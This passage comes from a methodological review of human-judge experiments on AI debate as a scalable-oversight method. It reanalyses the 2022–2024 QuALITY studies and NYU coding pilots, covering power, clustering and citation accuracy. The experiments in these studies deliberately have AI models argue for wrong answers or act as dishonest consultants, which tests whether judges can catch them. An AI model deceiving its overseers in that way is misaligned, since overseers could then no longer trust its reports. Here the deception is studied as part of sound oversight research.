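Researchers also have to recruit enough people to allow for those they will exclude. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) tested whether AI support improves people's classification accuracy. A simulation gave a target of 85 people in each of four conditions for 82% power. One of its two studies excluded 9% of participants and the other 38%, so the second had to recruit 551 people to keep 342. Of the 196 people who failed an attention check in the second study, 130 were in the group without AI support. Uneven exclusions like these can bias the comparison. If the people who remain in that group are unusually careful, their accuracy could hide a real benefit of AI support and produce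 a null result.

### Choosing the judges and the questions

Using the same judges in both arms takes little extra effort and can reduce the number of judges needed. In the clustered example for equivalence within 10 points, two separate groups would need 48 judges in total. If debate helps every judge equally, 32 judges who each do ten debates and ten consultancies give the same precision. With this design, researchers have to make sure that nobody judges the same story twice.

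Recruiting more judges, instead of giving each one more questions, is worth it until the cost of training them outweighs the gain in precision. If training takes $t$ hours per judge and each session takes $h$ person-hours, the cheapest number of sessions per judge is roughly

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{t}{h}\times\frac{1-\text{ICC}}{\text{ICC}}}.$$

With five hours of training, two hours per debate and an ICC of 0.026, the optimal number of debates per judge, $m$, is about 10. The debate arm then takes about 990 hours, compared with 1,080 hours at 20 debates per judge and 1,375 at 40. A moderate departure from the optimum therefore adds little time, but relying on a few judges who each judge many debates adds much more.

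Using the same questions in both arms can also reduce the number of judgments needed. If the two judges' results on a question have a correlation of 0.2, showing equivalence within 10 points requires 257 judgments per arm instead of 321, before allowing for clustering by judge. Experts who have read a story for a debate can also act as consultants on it, which saves reading time, but the analysis then has to allow for the same experts influencing both arms.

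Harder questions affect the required sample size in two opposing ways. Yes-or-no outcomes need larger samples as the proportions approach 50% (Saaibi Meléndez, Botero-Rodríguez and Rincón Rodríguez, 2023, *Samples in randomized clinical trials with interim analysis*). Showing equivalence within 10 points takes 411 judgments per arm if baseline accuracy is 60%, compared with 321 if it is 75%. But harder questions also leave more room for improvement, which can justify a wider margin. If the margin is a quarter of the gap between the baseline and a ceiling of 92.5%, a 75% baseline gives a margin of 4.4 points and requires about 1,680 judgments per arm, while a 60% baseline gives 8.1 points and requires about 620. Harder questions are therefore a good choice for researchers who base the margin on the room for improvement, as long as the questions are not hard merely because they are ambiguous.

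### Getting more from each judgment

A right-or-wrong verdict discards the judge's confidence, so it seems obvious that probabilities should give a more precise comparison. Whether they do depends on how the researchers score them. A *proper scoring rule*, like the logarithmic one of Michael and colleagues, rewards honest probabilities. Imagine judges whose confidence matches their accuracy. With consultancy, they are 60% sure in half of the cases and 90% sure in the other half, so their accuracy is 75%. Debate makes them 90% sure in two thirds of cases, which raises accuracy to 80%. The number of judgments needed to detect this improvement varies widely:

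| Measure | Independent judgments per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 1,091 |
| Quadratic score (proper) | about 1,080 |
| Logarithmic score (proper) | about 1,390 |
| Average probability given to the correct answer | about 370 |

The logarithmic score does worst because it penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that a few of them account for most of the variation. The average probability does best, but it isn't a proper rule, and judges paid by it earn most on average by claiming to be certain every time. Researchers could pay judges by a proper rule and analyse the average probability, provided they plan this in advance. But the average probability measures confidence as well as accuracy, so a protocol that only made fairly accurate judges more confident would seem to help, and a margin chosen for accuracy would no longer apply.

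Adjusting for judges' earlier accuracy is of limited use because a short test measures individual ability poorly. With an ICC of 0.026, giving each judge ten practice questions would save about 35 debates per arm in the study of equivalence within 10 points, but would require over 200 practice judgments. The adjustment is worthwhile if records of judges' accuracy already exist. Researchers can also adjust for a judge's initial belief about the question, as *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* did with people's initial certainty. That would add little in the 2023 debates because nearly all judges started close to 50%.

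### AI-written arguments, early stopping and shared protocols

Replacing the human experts with a model saves the most time. If the model writes the arguments and a judge needs half an hour to read them, 1,285 judgments take about 640 hours instead of 2,600. Online participants are also cheap. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* paid $5.60 per person plus a $1.60 bonus for accuracy, or roughly $2,000 for its final sample of 304. But a null result with AI-written arguments applies primarily to the model that wrote them. The 2026 guidelines list model updates during a study as a threat to its validity and recommend using one fixed version throughout. AI-written transcripts cost almost nothing, so there is little reason to show the same one to many judges.

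Researchers can sometimes finish a study early by analysing the data at planned interim points. Each look adds another chance of a false positive, so they have to raise the threshold for significance and plan for a larger maximum sample. Saaibi Meléndez and colleagues describe several ways to do this. Pocock's method uses the same threshold at every look, and with five looks and 80% power it increases the maximum sample by about 23%. The O'Brien–Fleming method requires very strong evidence at early looks and adds only about 3%. Both methods stop a study early when there is a clear difference, so they don't help shorten a study of a protocol that has no effect.

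The *inner wedge* method also stops a study when a significant difference has become unlikely, but stopping for that reason doesn't establish equivalence. Suppose a study designed to detect a 10-point gain stops halfway, with 124 independent judgments per arm and accuracies of 75% and 77%. Its 90% interval, ignoring any correction for the early look, still runs from about −7 to +11 points. Stopping saves money but leaves the researchers with an uninformative null. An informative null requires a stopping rule based on whether the interval excludes the gains that matter, with a correction for checking the interval repeatedly.

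Lakens expects that, for narrow margins, usually only a meta-analysis will have enough power. Laboratories can prepare for one by agreeing in advance to use the same protocol, questions and analysis. Five laboratories could reach 1,285 independent judgments per arm by collecting 257 each, but that total is enough only if debate helps equally in every laboratory. If the true gain has a standard deviation of 3 points between laboratories, five of them would need about 3,350 judgments per arm in total to show equivalence within 5 points on average, whereas 20 would need about 1,520. Using more laboratories therefore reduces the total number of judgments needed, though each new laboratory has to train its own judges and experts.

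Some researchers think small human studies should be descriptive. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that statistical power matters less in descriptive work on how people interact with AI, although larger studies are still more likely to capture the important interactions. The healthcare review likewise recommends a thorough qualitative study when participants are hard to find. With 30 debates, a team could examine which false arguments persuaded judges and which rebuttals they missed. The findings could improve the protocol or the training of judges without a claim about whether debate raises accuracy.

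## The two 2022 nulls on debate and reading comprehension

Parrish and colleagues ran two experiments in 2022 in which people answered QuALITY questions with and without written arguments, and later papers usually cite both as early failures of debate. The single-turn experiment is much stronger evidence, because it collected thousands of judgments and rules out all but a small benefit from the arguments. The two-turn experiment had at most 16 judges, and its paper reports neither a confidence interval nor the number of judgments, so readers can't tell which gains its null result rules out.

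### The single-turn study

Parrish and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers to read stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. For each question, one writer argued for the correct answer and another for a tempting wrong one. Neither writer was told which answer was correct. Each argument could have up to 500 characters, supported by one to three extracts from the story. For each judge who chose their answer, writers earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

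The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who had passed a short reading test. They had 90 seconds with the whole story for each question. They rotated through the three conditions (story alone, with extracts, and with extracts and arguments) but never judged the same question in more than one. Each question had three judges per condition. About a tenth of the tasks were easy attention checks, and the median worker got 89% of them right, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the null result.

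Parrish and colleagues show the overall results only in a chart. They print percentages separately for three groups of questions, according to how they chose the wrong option: hurried readers had often picked it, people who had read the whole story had called it the best distractor, or both.

| Why the researchers chose the wrong option | Story only | With extracts | With extracts and arguments | Gain from extracts | Further gain from arguments |
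|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reasons | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% | +5.3 | −1.6 |
| Hurried readers fell for it | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% | +3.8 | −2.8 |
| Full readers called it the best distractor | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% | +9.8 | −4.6 |

About half of the questions met both criteria. If the rest split evenly between the other two groups, overall accuracy was about 67.2% with the story alone, 73.2% with extracts, and 70.6% with extracts and arguments. On that assumption, adding the arguments lowered accuracy by 2.65 points in this sample. If the split was uneven, the drop could be anywhere from 2.2 to 3.1 points.

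The extracts raised accuracy by about 6 points, so judges' accuracy on this task could be improved. If nothing had helped these judges, the null result for the arguments would be much weaker evidence about whether arguments help.

The 6-point gain also complicates the paper's title, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. Debaters normally supply both extracts and arguments, and judges who had both scored about 3.4 points higher than judges who had only the story (95% interval +1.5 to +5.3, if the judgments are treated as independent). Single-turn debate did help in this sense, but apparently only because of the extracts.

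### Which gains the single-turn study excludes

Parrish and colleagues report no interval or significance test for the effect of the arguments, but the number of judgments is easy to estimate. They released 2,944 arguments, which make 1,472 pairs, one per question. With three judges per question, each condition had 4,416 judgments. The naive standard error for adding arguments to extracts is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.732 \times 0.268 + 0.706 \times 0.294}{4{,}416}} \approx 0.0096,$$

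which gives a margin of 1.9 points and a 95% interval from −4.5 to −0.8.

The true count may be higher, because the researchers did not release arguments about stories in QuALITY's hidden test set. Each of the 14 writers covered at most 26 stories and every story needed at least two writers, so the study used at most 182 stories, or about 2,400 questions. Even 2,400 questions would only reduce the margin to 1.5 points.

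Clustering makes a bigger difference. Of the 194 workers, 102 completed at least ten tasks in every condition. If those 102 did nearly all of the work, each made about 43 judgments per condition, and the interval depends on the ICC as follows:

| ICC for workers | Design effect | 95% interval for adding arguments to extracts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −4.5 to −0.8 |
| 0.026 | 2.1 | −5.4 to +0.1 |
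| 0.05 | 3.1 | −5.9 to +0.6 |
| 0.10 | 5.2 | −6.9 to +1.6 |

If the judgments were independent, the harm from the arguments would be statistically significant. Modest clustering makes the harm uncertain, but a large benefit is implausible in every row.

An ICC of 0.10 is probably too pessimistic. The paper reports correlations of 0.15 to 0.43 between a worker's accuracy in one condition and in another. With 43 judgments per condition, these correspond to ICCs of about 0.004 to 0.017 for ability that carries over between conditions. The table also treats the workers in the two conditions as separate people. Most worked in both, so some of the differences in ability cancel out. This effect is probably small, since the correlation between the two conditions being compared is 0.15.

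The writers are another source of uncertainty, because there were only 14 and others might have argued better. If the effect of the arguments varied between writers with a standard deviation of 5 points, that alone would create a margin of error of about 2.6 points. Even combined with an ICC of 0.10 and the least favourable mix of questions, this puts the upper limit at only about 3 points. The researchers released the judgments and the arguments, so anyone can replace these assumptions with a two-way clustered analysis.

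Whether 3 points would matter depends on the room for improvement. *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022), a forum post by the study's senior author, reports that people with unlimited time and no arguments get about 90% of these questions right. Judges with extracts got 73%, which is 17 points lower, and a quarter of that gap is about 4 points. By that standard, the study is an informative null on the benefits of adding arguments. It is less informative about harm, since most rows of the table are compatible with a loss of 5 points.

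The limit applies to the average judge, and some judges ignored the arguments. In a survey of 91 of the more active workers, 21 said they had chosen not to use the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading. If the arguments had no effect on those people, a 3-point limit on the average gain becomes a limit of about 4 points for everyone else. The others may not have read the arguments closely. Two arguments of the maximum length take about 40 seconds to read at an ordinary speed, but the median judge spent only 57 seconds on a question with arguments and 54 on one without. Judges must have skimmed the arguments or spent less time on something else, such as searching the story.

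### The two-turn study

In the single-turn study, the writers argued independently, so nobody pointed out the flaws in a misleading argument. Parrish and colleagues thought debate might need such rebuttals to work. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, they hired new writers to attack the existing arguments. Judges answered once after reading the original arguments and again after reading the counter-arguments. In the comparison condition, judges saw the extracts from each round but none of the arguments. Judges had up to five minutes for each judgment, instead of 90 seconds.

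The researchers recruited 32 freelancers as judges, tested them in a pilot and kept the 16 who did best once they could see the story. This excluded careless judges, but it may also have favoured people who are good at finding answers in a text and so have less to gain from arguments.

Judges answered on a seven-point slider whose middle position meant abstaining. Under the "simple" incentives, it paid to abstain unless they were at least 60% sure. Under the stricter ones, the threshold was 75%. The published table counts abstentions separately, so accuracy has to be recalculated as correct answers divided by correct and incorrect ones:

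| Incentives | Judgment | Extracts only | Extracts and arguments | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | After the first round | 81% | 78% | −3.3 |
| Simple | After the second round | 81% | 78% | −3.3 |
| Strict | After the first round | 82% | 82% | −0.2 |
| Strict | After the second round | 83% | 83% | 0.0 |

Leaving out abstentions could distort the comparison if arguments affect which questions people skip. Counting every abstention as a mistake instead gives gains of −2.6 and −2.0 points after the second round, so the arguments didn't improve measured accuracy under either method.

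The counter-arguments themselves also added little. Under strict incentives, judges abstained less in their second judgment than in their first, which raised the share of correct answers by 4.1 points without increasing the share of wrong ones. But the share of correct answers also rose by 3.4 points among judges who saw only the additional extracts. As in the single-turn study, most of the improvement seems to come from the evidence.

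Parrish and colleagues tested for differences with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares each judge's results across conditions. With abstentions removed, they found no significant effect of the arguments, the round or the incentives. The one test statistic they report, F(1,12) = 13.2, is for the effect of incentives on the full seven-point ratings. For a factor with two levels, the second number in brackets is the number of judges minus one, so the analysis apparently included 13 of the 16 judges. They don't explain what happened to the other three.

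### Bounding the missing interval

Without an interval or the number of judgments, we can't tell how informative the two-turn null is. But if the reported percentages are shares of one pooled set of judgments, we can work out the minimum number. Under simple incentives without arguments, judges were correct 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.1% and abstained 8.0% in the first round. In the second round, the figures were 74.8%, 17.5% and 7.7%. The smallest number of judgments that produces all six percentages after rounding is 286, with 214 correct answers in each round. The same method gives at least 309 judgments under simple incentives with arguments, and at least 270 without arguments and 218 with them under strict incentives.

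The number could also be much larger, since an appendix illustrates the bonuses with a judge who gives 200 responses. If 13 judges each gave 200 responses under each incentive scheme, half of them with arguments, there would be 1,300 responses per condition. The table gives 95% intervals for the gain after the second round in both cases. Because the same judges worked with and without arguments, clustering by judge matters only if arguments help some judges more than others. The last two rows assume that this gain varies between judges with a standard deviation of 5 points, and they use the *t* distribution for 13 judges.

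| Assumption | Simple incentives | Strict incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible counts, arguments affect all judges equally | −10.1 to +3.4 | −7.6 to +7.5 |
| Smallest possible counts, effect varies between judges | −11.4 to +4.8 | −8.9 to +8.9 |
| 1,300 judgments per condition, effect varies between judges | −8.0 to +1.4 | −4.7 to +4.7 |

The study under strict incentives is informative about gains of 5 points or more if it had 1,300 judgments per condition, but not if it had the smallest counts. A quarter of the gap between these judges' accuracy and 90% is only about 2 points, and only the largest sample under simple incentives excludes a gain of that size. The bounds also assume that the researchers pooled the judgments. If they instead averaged the judges' individual percentages, the count can't be inferred from the rounding, and the intervals could be wider.

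### What the researchers concluded

Parrish and colleagues' conclusions don't match the strength of their evidence. They are cautious about the single-turn study, which is precise enough to exclude a moderate gain, but they treat the two-turn study, whose precision is unknown, as showing that debate doesn't help with reading comprehension. In the two-turn paper, they also warn that debate could be harmful when judges have little incentive to abstain, although they acknowledge that the 3-point loss behind this warning was not statistically significant. However, they limit the conclusion to this kind of task and allow that debate could help with highly technical questions.

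Part of the difference is that the single-turn paper's caution is about scope. A narrow interval gives a precise estimate of how much these arguments helped these judges on these questions, but it doesn't show what a longer exchange would do. Bowman made the same distinction when he announced the single-turn result, calling it "a very slight update" towards thinking that debate is difficult to use in practice and telling readers that it probably shouldn't change their view unless they were interested in this exact application.

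Paul Christiano, one of the people who proposed debate, replied that he strongly suspected multi-turn debates could handle these questions. If they couldn't, he thought that should significantly change our views of debate or of human reasoning. When the two-turn study was also negative, Bowman reported that his group was still broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task with such limited time and discussion. That was reasonable, because a single written rebuttal is much more limited than the debates Christiano had in mind, and the result was too imprecise to justify a large change of view even about single rebuttals.

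### How later papers cite the two studies

Later citations omit most of these qualifications. Kenton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the one-turn and two-turn experiments "failed to significantly improve judge accuracy". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, uses the same words. That wording is accurate for the two-turn study. For the single-turn study, it implies a significance test that Parrish and colleagues didn't report, and it doesn't specify the baseline. Arguments didn't improve accuracy over extracts, but extracts and arguments together improved it over the story alone.

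In 2026, Carro and colleagues described the findings more generally, citing the two studies as evidence that, on QuALITY, "short debates without full information access fail to improve judge accuracy". The present tense makes two particular results read as a general rule about short debates on these questions, and one of the results is too imprecise to support that rule. Information access is also a poor explanation of why later studies succeeded. In the 2022 experiments, the writers had read the whole story and the judges could look at it for a limited time. The judges in the 2023 New York University study, who did benefit from debate, had less access because they could see only what the debaters quoted.

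*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) says that standard debate often failed to beat simple baselines until recent work made debaters more persuasive. Its examples of that work include the 2023 study, but that study compared debate with consultancy, not with extracts alone. Debate can beat a single expert who lies half of the time even if arguments add nothing to well-chosen quotations, so the 2023 result doesn't overturn the 2022 null results.

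None of these citations gives the number of judges or the size of the gain that the data could exclude. The two-turn study tested rebuttals, but with too little reported precision to show whether they make a worthwhile difference. Without those details, a reader who sees the two studies side by side will naturally think that the two-turn study confirmed the single-turn one and extended its result to rebuttals.

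### Why a precise null may not carry over

Michael and colleagues, who include two of the researchers from the two-turn study, give three reasons why debate might succeed in their 2023 setting after failing in 2022. They let debates continue until the judge was satisfied, so a debater always had to expect another challenge. They also let judges ask questions, and they hid the story, which forced judges to rely on the debaters. Because they hid the story and chose questions slightly differently, they warn against comparing their absolute accuracy figures with the earlier ones.

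Of these, access to the story probably matters most for interpreting the single-turn null. Judges there answered about two thirds of the questions correctly with only the text and 90 seconds, and they could click on an extract to go straight to its place in the story. Michael and colleagues suspect that such judges pay little attention to the arguments. The survey and the small difference in completion times fit that explanation. If so, the study precisely measured the value of arguments that judges could ignore, and a larger sample would only have made that estimate more precise.

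The time limit is a less likely cause of the null result. In a pilot, Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and accuracy hardly changed. Judges who had only the story improved the most with more time, which suggests that a lack of time to read the arguments was not the main problem. The researchers concede that two minutes may still be too short. The two-turn study raised the limit to five minutes and again found no benefit, which would be useful evidence if the interval around its estimate were known to be narrow.

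Poor writing is also an unlikely explanation. In the two-turn study, the researchers rated a sample of the arguments on a ten-point scale. Every type averaged above 7, with arguments for correct answers slightly ahead. They also found that 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers and 85% of those for wrong ones responded directly to the argument they were meant to attack.

The questions may be a bigger obstacle. Some had one clearly false answer, which put the writer defending it at a strong disadvantage. Others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers were partly defensible. In a comment on Bowman's post, Beth Barnes described a similar problem in her own debate experiments on a short story. Debaters often couldn't explain why a passage seemed to imply something, and the evidence could be spread over many quotations that each counted for little.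 But she guessed that the single-turn study was limited mainly by how short the exchange was.

The 2023 study can't show which of these explanations is right, because Michael and colleagues changed the length of the debates, the judge's role and access to the story all at once, and had no condition in which judges saw the extracts without the arguments. An experiment that hid the story but kept the 2022 comparison would show whether arguments add anything to extracts when judges can't look for the answer themselves.

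## The 2023 and 2024 studies: a marginal gain, an ambiguous null and an abandoned pilot

The New York University study of 2023 was the first to find that debate helps human judges, but the evidence for its main result is weak. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people to serve as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team and six were members of the research team. Between February and August they completed 413 sessions, with either humans or GPT-4 as the experts:

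| Condition | Correct judgments | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 130 of 154 | 84% | 79% to 90% |
| Human consultancy | 71 of 96 | 74% | 65% to 83% |
| AI debate | 68 of 87 | 78% | 69% to 87% |
| AI consultancy | 61 of 76 | 80% | 71% to 89% |

The paper gives rounded percentages rather than counts, but in three of the conditions only one count matches the reported percentage. For human debate, the percentages in the error analysis imply 24 mistakes. Accuracy in human debate came within about 8 points of the estimated ceiling of 92.5%.

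### A gain on the edge of significance

With human experts, debate's accuracy gain over consultancy was 10.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from almost exactly zero to +20.9. Michael and colleagues report p = 0.04. The counts above reproduce that figure with the usual test for two proportions, which estimates the standard error by pooling both groups. If the standard error is computed separately for each group, as in the interval, p is 0.051. With the continuity correction that some software applies by default, it is 0.06. If a single debate judge had picked the other answer, even the usual test would have given 0.06. (An appendix lists 155 human debates instead of 154, and one extra mistake would also be enough to lose significance.)

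All of these figures treat the judgments as independent. A 7% increase in variance from clustering by judge would be enough to push p above 0.05. If different people had judged the two conditions, with about eight debates or five consultancies each, an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.013 would produce that increase. Judges clearly differed in accuracy, since the top half were right in at least 90% of human debates.

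Michael and colleagues checked this with a mixed model that accounts for differences between judges in overall skill and in how well they do in each condition. The result stays just under the 0.05 threshold, at p = 0.0487. The change is small, probably because many of the same people judged both conditions. But if the p-value comes from a normal distribution, as is usual for such models, it is slightly too low for a study with at most 19 judges. A *t* distribution would give about 0.06. The model also omits the debaters, who came from the same small group and could each influence many judgments. Stories and questions seem to matter less, because judgments about the same story varied about as much as judgments in general.

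The order of data collection is a separate problem that standard errors don't account for. Human debates began in February, but the researchers didn't develop consultancy until June. By the time the researchers were holding regular feedback sessions, the participants were experienced with human debates but still learning to judge consultancies. Some of the 10-point gain could therefore come from practice. Someone could examine this with the public dataset, *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"*, by comparing only sessions from the same months and the same judges.

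A study of this size would detect a true gain of 10 points slightly less than half the time. Only observed gains of about 10 points or more could be statistically significant, so the estimate is probably too high. If debate truly added 5 points, the significant results from such studies would average about 13 points.

### The AI null and the claim about skill

With GPT-4 as the expert, debate did 2.1 points worse than consultancy (95% confidence interval −14.6 to +10.4). Michael and colleagues say in their introduction that they found "no difference", but in their results section they say, more accurately, that they did not detect a significant one. Only about 12 points of improvement were possible from the baseline of 80%, and the data are consistent with debate achieving most of that. A one-sided test at the 5% level excludes gains above 8.4 points, but an equivalence test with a 10-point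 margin fails because it can't exclude a 10-point loss (p = 0.11).

Clustering of sessions by judge makes this null even less informative. In the mixed model, the estimated differences between judges were far larger in AI consultancy than elsewhere. A judge one standard deviation below average would be right about 52% of the time, and one the same distance above average about 97%. If each judge had about five such sessions, this spread would widen the interval to roughly −18 to +14. But the estimate of the spread is very uncertain because it comes from only 76 sessions.

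Michael and colleagues combine the two comparisons into a more ambitious claim: with more skilled debaters, debate gets better and consultancy gets worse. This matters a great deal for the case for debate, because future AI systems will presumably argue better than GPT-4 did. It is tempting to think that one significant gain and one null result already show a difference between human and AI experts. But that difference needs its own interval:

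| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human debate minus AI debate | +6.3 | −4.1 to +16.7 |
| Human consultancy minus AI consultancy | −6.3 | −18.8 to +6.2 |
| Debate's gain with humans minus its gain with AI | +12.6 | −3.7 to +28.8 |

None of the three estimates is significant (the last has a p-value of 0.13), though they point in the predicted direction. The study had 80% power only if debate's gain was at least 23 points larger with humans than with AI, so it couldn't have settled the question unless the effect of skill was very large.

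Humans and GPT-4 also differed in more than skill. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as humans did, and at least a quarter of what it quoted was repetition. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that training for honesty may also have made it an unusually poor liar. Their error analysis offers some independent support for the skill claim. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had left out important evidence that a better debater might have used. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which should become harder as consultants improve. But these percentages are based on 24 debates and 25 consultancies, and better dishonest debaters might cause new mistakes. The skill claim is a reasonable hypothesis that the 2023 data slightly support.

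### Was it really a negative result?

In November 2023 the user habryka (2023) linked to the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, under the title *Debate helps supervise human experts*. One reader replied that academic incentives would produce an optimistic abstract whatever the data showed, and called the study a "de-facto negative result". The reader pointed to the wide error bars and noted that only one pair of conditions differed significantly, at p = 0.04, possibly without a correction for multiple tests.

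The suspicion about incentives is hard to sustain, since some of the same researchers had published two null results on debate in 2022. The overlap between the error bars is also weaker evidence against a difference than it looks. One of the researchers said the bars were 95% intervals, not standard deviations. Two such intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant, as those for human debate and consultancy do by about 4 points, because the uncertainty of a difference is smaller than the two margins added together.

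On multiple testing, the researcher replied that human debate against human consultancy had been the primary comparison, the one where the team expected a clear difference. If so, no correction is necessary. Four conditions make six possible pairs, and correcting for all of them would raise p to about 0.26, but most of those pairs would never have been the paper's main result. Correcting only for the two comparisons between debate and consultancy would give 0.09. The team can't have chosen the primary comparison before it started collecting data, because consultancy didn't exist as a condition until June. It could still have chosen it before seeing any consultancy results, and a dated analysis plan would have shown whether it did.

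The researcher also gave reasons why a debate experiment might fail even if debate works. One is that human debates take so many hours that the samples will be small. This explains the wide interval but doesn't narrow it. It is a good reason not to dismiss debate after a null result, but this result was positive.

The knowledge gap between the experts and the judge was also small, just one story that takes about half an hour to read. A persistent judge could question a consultant until satisfied, so consultancy was a fairly strong baseline. The researcher expects debate to help more as the gap grows. That prediction is plausible, but the study didn't vary the gap to test it, and it can't make up for weak evidence at the gap the study used.

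A second member of the team argued that careful judges could reach at least 90% in debates, because many of the mistakes were easy to avoid. The two researchers in the discussion had judged 36 human debates without an error, which gives a lower limit of about 90% for their accuracy. But they were identified as the two best judges after the results were in, and they knew the protocol better than almost anyone. Their record shows that high accuracy is possible, but it is weak evidence of how accurately a lab's trained employees would judge. It also doesn't show a larger gain from debate, because that would require comparing it with their own accuracy in consultancy.

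The strongest part of the defence is efficiency. Judges of human debates stopped after 2.7 rounds on average, compared with 4.0 for consultancy (p < 0.0001), and the critic accepted this point. Debate was also the only condition in which the average judge scored better than someone who stayed at 50% and stopped at once (−0.89 against −1). Even if debate were only as accurate as consultancy, reaching that accuracy in about two thirds of the rounds would be useful.

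The critic was right that p = 0.04 from a study like this is weak evidence, but it still favours debate. The interval includes almost no losses, and its upper limit of 21 points is past the ceiling.

### A larger study with AI debaters

Khan and colleagues collected far more data by using copies of GPT-4-Turbo as the experts. Each copy wrote 16 versions of every argument, and another copy picked the most persuasive. The researchers hired 30 judges and kept the 21 whose answers agreed most with the others' and who wrote the best explanations, deliberately not selecting for accuracy. The final test produced 953 judgments on 47 questions from QuALITY.

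Each protocol had two versions. In the interactive one, the human judge could question the experts between rounds. In the static one, the judge read a finished transcript, and in consultancy an AI model had already asked the questions. Judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Khan and colleagues report p = 0.001 for the difference between the static versions and p = 0.048 for the interactive ones. The gains below assume that each of the four conditions had a quarter of the judgments, and the two separate gains are inferred from the p-values:

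| Comparison | Accuracy gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Debate over consultancy, both versions | 10 points | +5 to +15 |
| Static debate over static consultancy | about 12 points | +5 to +19 |
| Interactive debate over interactive consultancy | about 7 points | 0 to +14 |
| Interactive debate over static debate | 0 points | −6 to +6 |

The design limits the effect of clustering. Every judge worked under all four conditions, the researchers rotated the questions among them, and each judge saw a freshly generated transcript. The gain from debate may still vary between judges, and especially between questions. If the true gain had a standard deviation of 5 points between judges and 15 between questions, the combined interval would widen to about +3 to +17. The overall gain would still be clear, but the interactive comparison would no longer be significant.

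Judges without a transcript scored 60%, about 28 points below the 88% that judges scored with debate. This comparison is less controlled because the unaided judges answered a separate set of 24 questions.

This positive paper also contains a null result. Khan and colleagues found the same accuracy in static and interactive debate and concluded that more interaction does not improve accuracy. The interval of about ±6 points is too wide to support so firm a conclusion. Judges were already 88% accurate, so even a 3-point improvement would have removed a quarter of their mistakes.

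### Underpowered studies or different set-ups?

The gain over consultancy was about 10 points both in the 2024 study and with human experts in 2023. The 2024 study measured it with less than half the standard error, which makes the 2023 result more believable than it was on its own.

Khan and colleagues' estimate of a 10-point gain appears to conflict with the 2023 study's null result for GPT-4, an estimate of −2.1 points. They write that the 2023 study "found no positive results" with AI debaters, and explain that it focused on human ones. But the two estimates differ by about 12 points, with an interval from −1 to +25, so they could reflect the same true gain. If that gain were 10 points, the 2023 comparison would have been significant only about 40% of the time, so low power is enough to explain the null result.

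The set-ups also differed, and stronger debaters are the most obvious reason the true effects might differ. But Khan and colleagues' own preliminary experiments suggest that stronger debaters aren't the whole explanation. In the first experiment, which had 567 judgments, the debaters were GPT-4-32k, the model used in 2023, and their arguments weren't selected for persuasiveness. Debate still beat consultancy, as it did in every later run that compared the two. This makes it more likely that the 2023 null was bad luck, but doesn't prove it, because the prompts, the judges and the number of rounds also changed between the studies.

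Khan and colleagues also provide better evidence on debaters' skill. AI judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, and less accurate when consultants were. In another experiment, with 519 judgments by humans, they used two weaker models, and accuracy in debate was lower than in any of the runs with GPT-4 models. However, the questions were different, and the two weaker models led to very similar accuracy even though one was much more persuasive to AI judges. This supports a difference between weak and strong debaters, but does not yet show that accuracy improves steadily with skill.

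The single-turn null from 2022 is more precise, so low power can't explain it, but that study compared arguments with extracts alone, not with consultancy. In one experiment with an AI judge, Khan and colleagues tested quotations alone, arguments alone, and both together. Quotations alone gave the highest accuracy, and adding arguments lowered it by making the wrong side more persuasive. An AI judge may not react as people do, but 13 of the 16 human judges who answered a survey also said they relied mostly on the quotations. The 2022 and 2024 findings are consistent if an opponent mainly helps by bringing out evidence that a dishonest consultant would hide.

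Later accounts tend to leave out the consultancy baseline. Quanta Magazine described the 2024 paper, along with one from Google DeepMind, as offering "the first empirical evidence" that debate between two language models helps a judge. But judges of the AI debates in 2023 were already right 78% of the time on questions where guessing gives 50%. The new finding in 2024 was a clear advantage over consultancy. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the New York University researchers said that Khan and colleagues "saw the same result", and took the 2023 study as evidence for using debate on hard tasks once models are strong enough, though the researcher added that the study covered only one domain.

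### The coding pilots

Members of the New York University group next tried a much larger gap in knowledge. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which people with no programming experience decided which of two outputs a short program would produce. The five judges had already worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments. Together they judged ten debates and ten consultancies in each pilot, all on the same four questions, and they could use a search engine.

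| Pilot | Debate | Consultancy | Accuracy gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, with GPT-4-Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | −20 points | −51 to +11 |
| Second, with Claude 3 Opus and harder questions | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | −10 points | −42 to +24 |
| Both combined | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 | −15 points | −37 to +7 |

The intervals use a method suited to small counts but ignore clustering, which was probably severe. For example, both mistakes in the first pilot's debates were on the same question. The data are compatible with debate being somewhat helpful, useless or very harmful. With ten sessions per condition, even a perfect score in debate would have been significantly better than consultancy under Fisher's exact test only if consultancy judges had got five or fewer right.

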